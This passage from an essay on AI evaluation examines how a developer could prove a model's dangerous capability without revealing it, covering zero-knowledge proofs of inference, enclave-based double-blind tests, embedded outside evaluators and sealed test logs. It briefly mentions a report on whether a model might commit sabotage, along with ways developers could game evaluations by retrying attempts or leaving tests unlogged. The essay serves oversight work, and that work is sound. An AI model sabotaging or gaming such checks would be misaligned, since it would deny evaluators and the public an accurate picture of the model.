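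The proofs also cover a slightly different model. Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, and their results can change with the hardware or the number of requests handled at once. A proof needs exact integers, so both systems prove an integer copy of the model. Sable's copy of the 32-billion-parameter model agrees with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions, and one different token can change everything after it. Larkfield would have to run the waterworks test on the copy, which might not score 9 out of 20.

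A proof of inference covers what the model wrote but not how the simulated valves responded. Larkfield could run the simulator and the grading program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine and prove those too, if they were small enough. It would also have to rule out retrying an attempt until the model succeeded. Sable helps because it derives the random seed from a number the client supplies. If the government evaluator supplied that number for each attempt, Larkfield would get only one valid answer to each prompt. FlashProve doesn't provide this safeguard because it doesn't check random choices.

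*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster method, in which the prover commits to all the model's internal values and opens a few that the verifier picks. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for the same Llama 2 model. But the method's security depends on both cryptography and the assumption that different computations produce distinguishable values.

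### Tests inside sealed hardware

Attested hardware adds far less computing time but requires trust in the companies that make and run the chips. An enclave is a protected environment on a computer, with memory that even the computer's owner can't read. Suppose the government evaluator wants to run its own version of the waterworks test on Larkfield's model without showing Larkfield the prompts, and Larkfield doesn't want to hand over the model.

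1. One side starts an enclave on a rented machine, which hashes each layer of software as it loads.
2. The chip signs the hashes with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The signed report includes a nonce from the person checking it, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. Both sides compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run.
4. If the hashes match, Larkfield sends in its encrypted model and the evaluator sends in its encrypted prompts.
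5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Larkfield could add the signed report to its record as evidence that a particular grading program had tested a particular model. To forge the report, someone would need the chip's secret key or the manufacturer's help.

Trask and colleagues describe the first use of this method, in the summer of 2026, on a company's secret model and an outsider's secret questions. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own questions. According to MINT Research, a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset.

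Trask and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's measurements that the extra computing time is below 5%. Sable, by comparison, takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to generate it. The harder part of the pilot was getting lawyers to agree and engineers to review each other's code.

The pilot also fell short of its own design. Google couldn't replace all its private code with open-source code in time, so AVERI had to accept some private code that it couldn't inspect. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to check its hash. Google owned the model and the cloud service and ran the service that signed and verified the enclave's report, so anyone who distrusted Google would have gained little from that report.

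According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential account of its findings, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot showed that two organisations can test a model without exposing each other's secrets, so the method would suit hazardous prompts. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) suggest using the method for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies. The largest models need many processors, and Trask and colleagues leave that case for future work.

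### Readers inside the company

Outside readers already see some unpublished safety reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, says Anthropic gave it the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of AI systems doing AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Its objections included the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on.

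Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Larkfield's custodian could publish a similar statement at every review to tell the journalist whether the sealed files were likely to change her mind.

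On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord at the end of the month, which included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

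The companies then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic and roughly the same internal access as its own risk staff. They can't see customer data, privileged legal correspondence or, in general, the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly that it thinks Anthropic has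 cut too much, without revealing what was cut.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable.
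- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire is studying the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about an unlogged test.

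An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other large contracts with the companies they assess. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that companies pay for audits but not choose the auditor, a rule that would be sensible for Larkfield's auditor too.

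### Showing capability with harmless results

A developer can sometimes show that an unreleased model is powerful without revealing anything dangerous. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with machine-checked proofs. Anyone can run the checking program on those proofs without trusting OpenAI or accessing the model.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had done the same on a smaller scale in August. Quartz (2026) reports that a 249-page manuscript accompanied the ten results, along with files for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In Lean, the word "sorry" marks an unproved step, and these files contained none. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English one, just as the waterworks manager has to read the predicate of an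 exploit proof.

The proofs don't show how reliable the model is. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten solutions but hadn't said how many problems it tried without success. The model is extraordinary if it solved every problem OpenAI tried, but if OpenAI tried a thousand, the model solved 1% of them and the whole effort could have cost up to $2 million. OpenAI could have settled this by registering its list of problems beforehand. The same question applies to the 722 manuscripts.

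The proofs also can't show how much people helped the model, and skill at mathematics is only indirect evidence that a model can attack a waterworks. Larkfield could provide more direct evidence by having its model break into an old controller that nobody uses any more, then publishing everything. It would first have to make sure that the same method didn't work on newer controllers.

Mathematical results can be hazardous too. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography among the fields in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra produced new results. Some of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on lattice problems, so a developer should check for security consequences before publishing hundreds of proofs at once.

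### Objections to the protocol

A public log may show rivals and attackers where to look. Gidney made a similar complaint about Google's quantum proofs, and an entry labelled "waterworks" would attract the same attention. Larkfield should therefore log every test, however dull, under a neutral label and seal them all the same way. An entry would then reveal only that the company had run a test. After the first review, the entries that stay sealed would stand out, but by then the software's makers would have had six months to work on a fix. The deciders could also keep a random sample of harmless records sealed for another year as decoys. If even the topic of a result would help an attacker, Larkfield could make the entry without announcing it.

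Custodians will attract thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A custodian that held dangerous findings from every developer would be a far more valuable target. It should keep the prompts and transcripts encrypted on machines with no network connection, and split the decryption key among several people. Different developers could use different custodians, so that one break-in wouldn't expose everyone's findings.

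The most serious weakness is that developers choose what to log. If Larkfield runs a test and never registers it, the log still looks complete and the hashes match. An embedded evaluator could catch some omissions by comparing the log with the company's internal records of which tests its computers ran. METR's team at Anthropic may have enough access to do this. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's first four assessments covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. MINT Research describes an Illinois act that will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. Those audits could help by covering the log if the developer's safety policy promised to keep one.

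Some results may never be safe to open, such as a new way of making a virus, because nobody can patch human biology the way software makers patch a faulty program. The deciders could still open the test plan and the scores, and the custodian could confirm at each review that the sealed files matched the root. The custodian would also have to renew the commitment with a stronger hash function when the old one began to look weak.

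After several reviews, the deciders might conclude that keeping the method is riskier than losing it, and order everyone to destroy their copies. The log would still contain the root, the receipt and the custodian's account of what it had read, but nobody could check the method against them. Under the disclosure levels that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed, Larkfield could still make a strong but qualified claim, because a confidential panel had examined the evidence while it existed.
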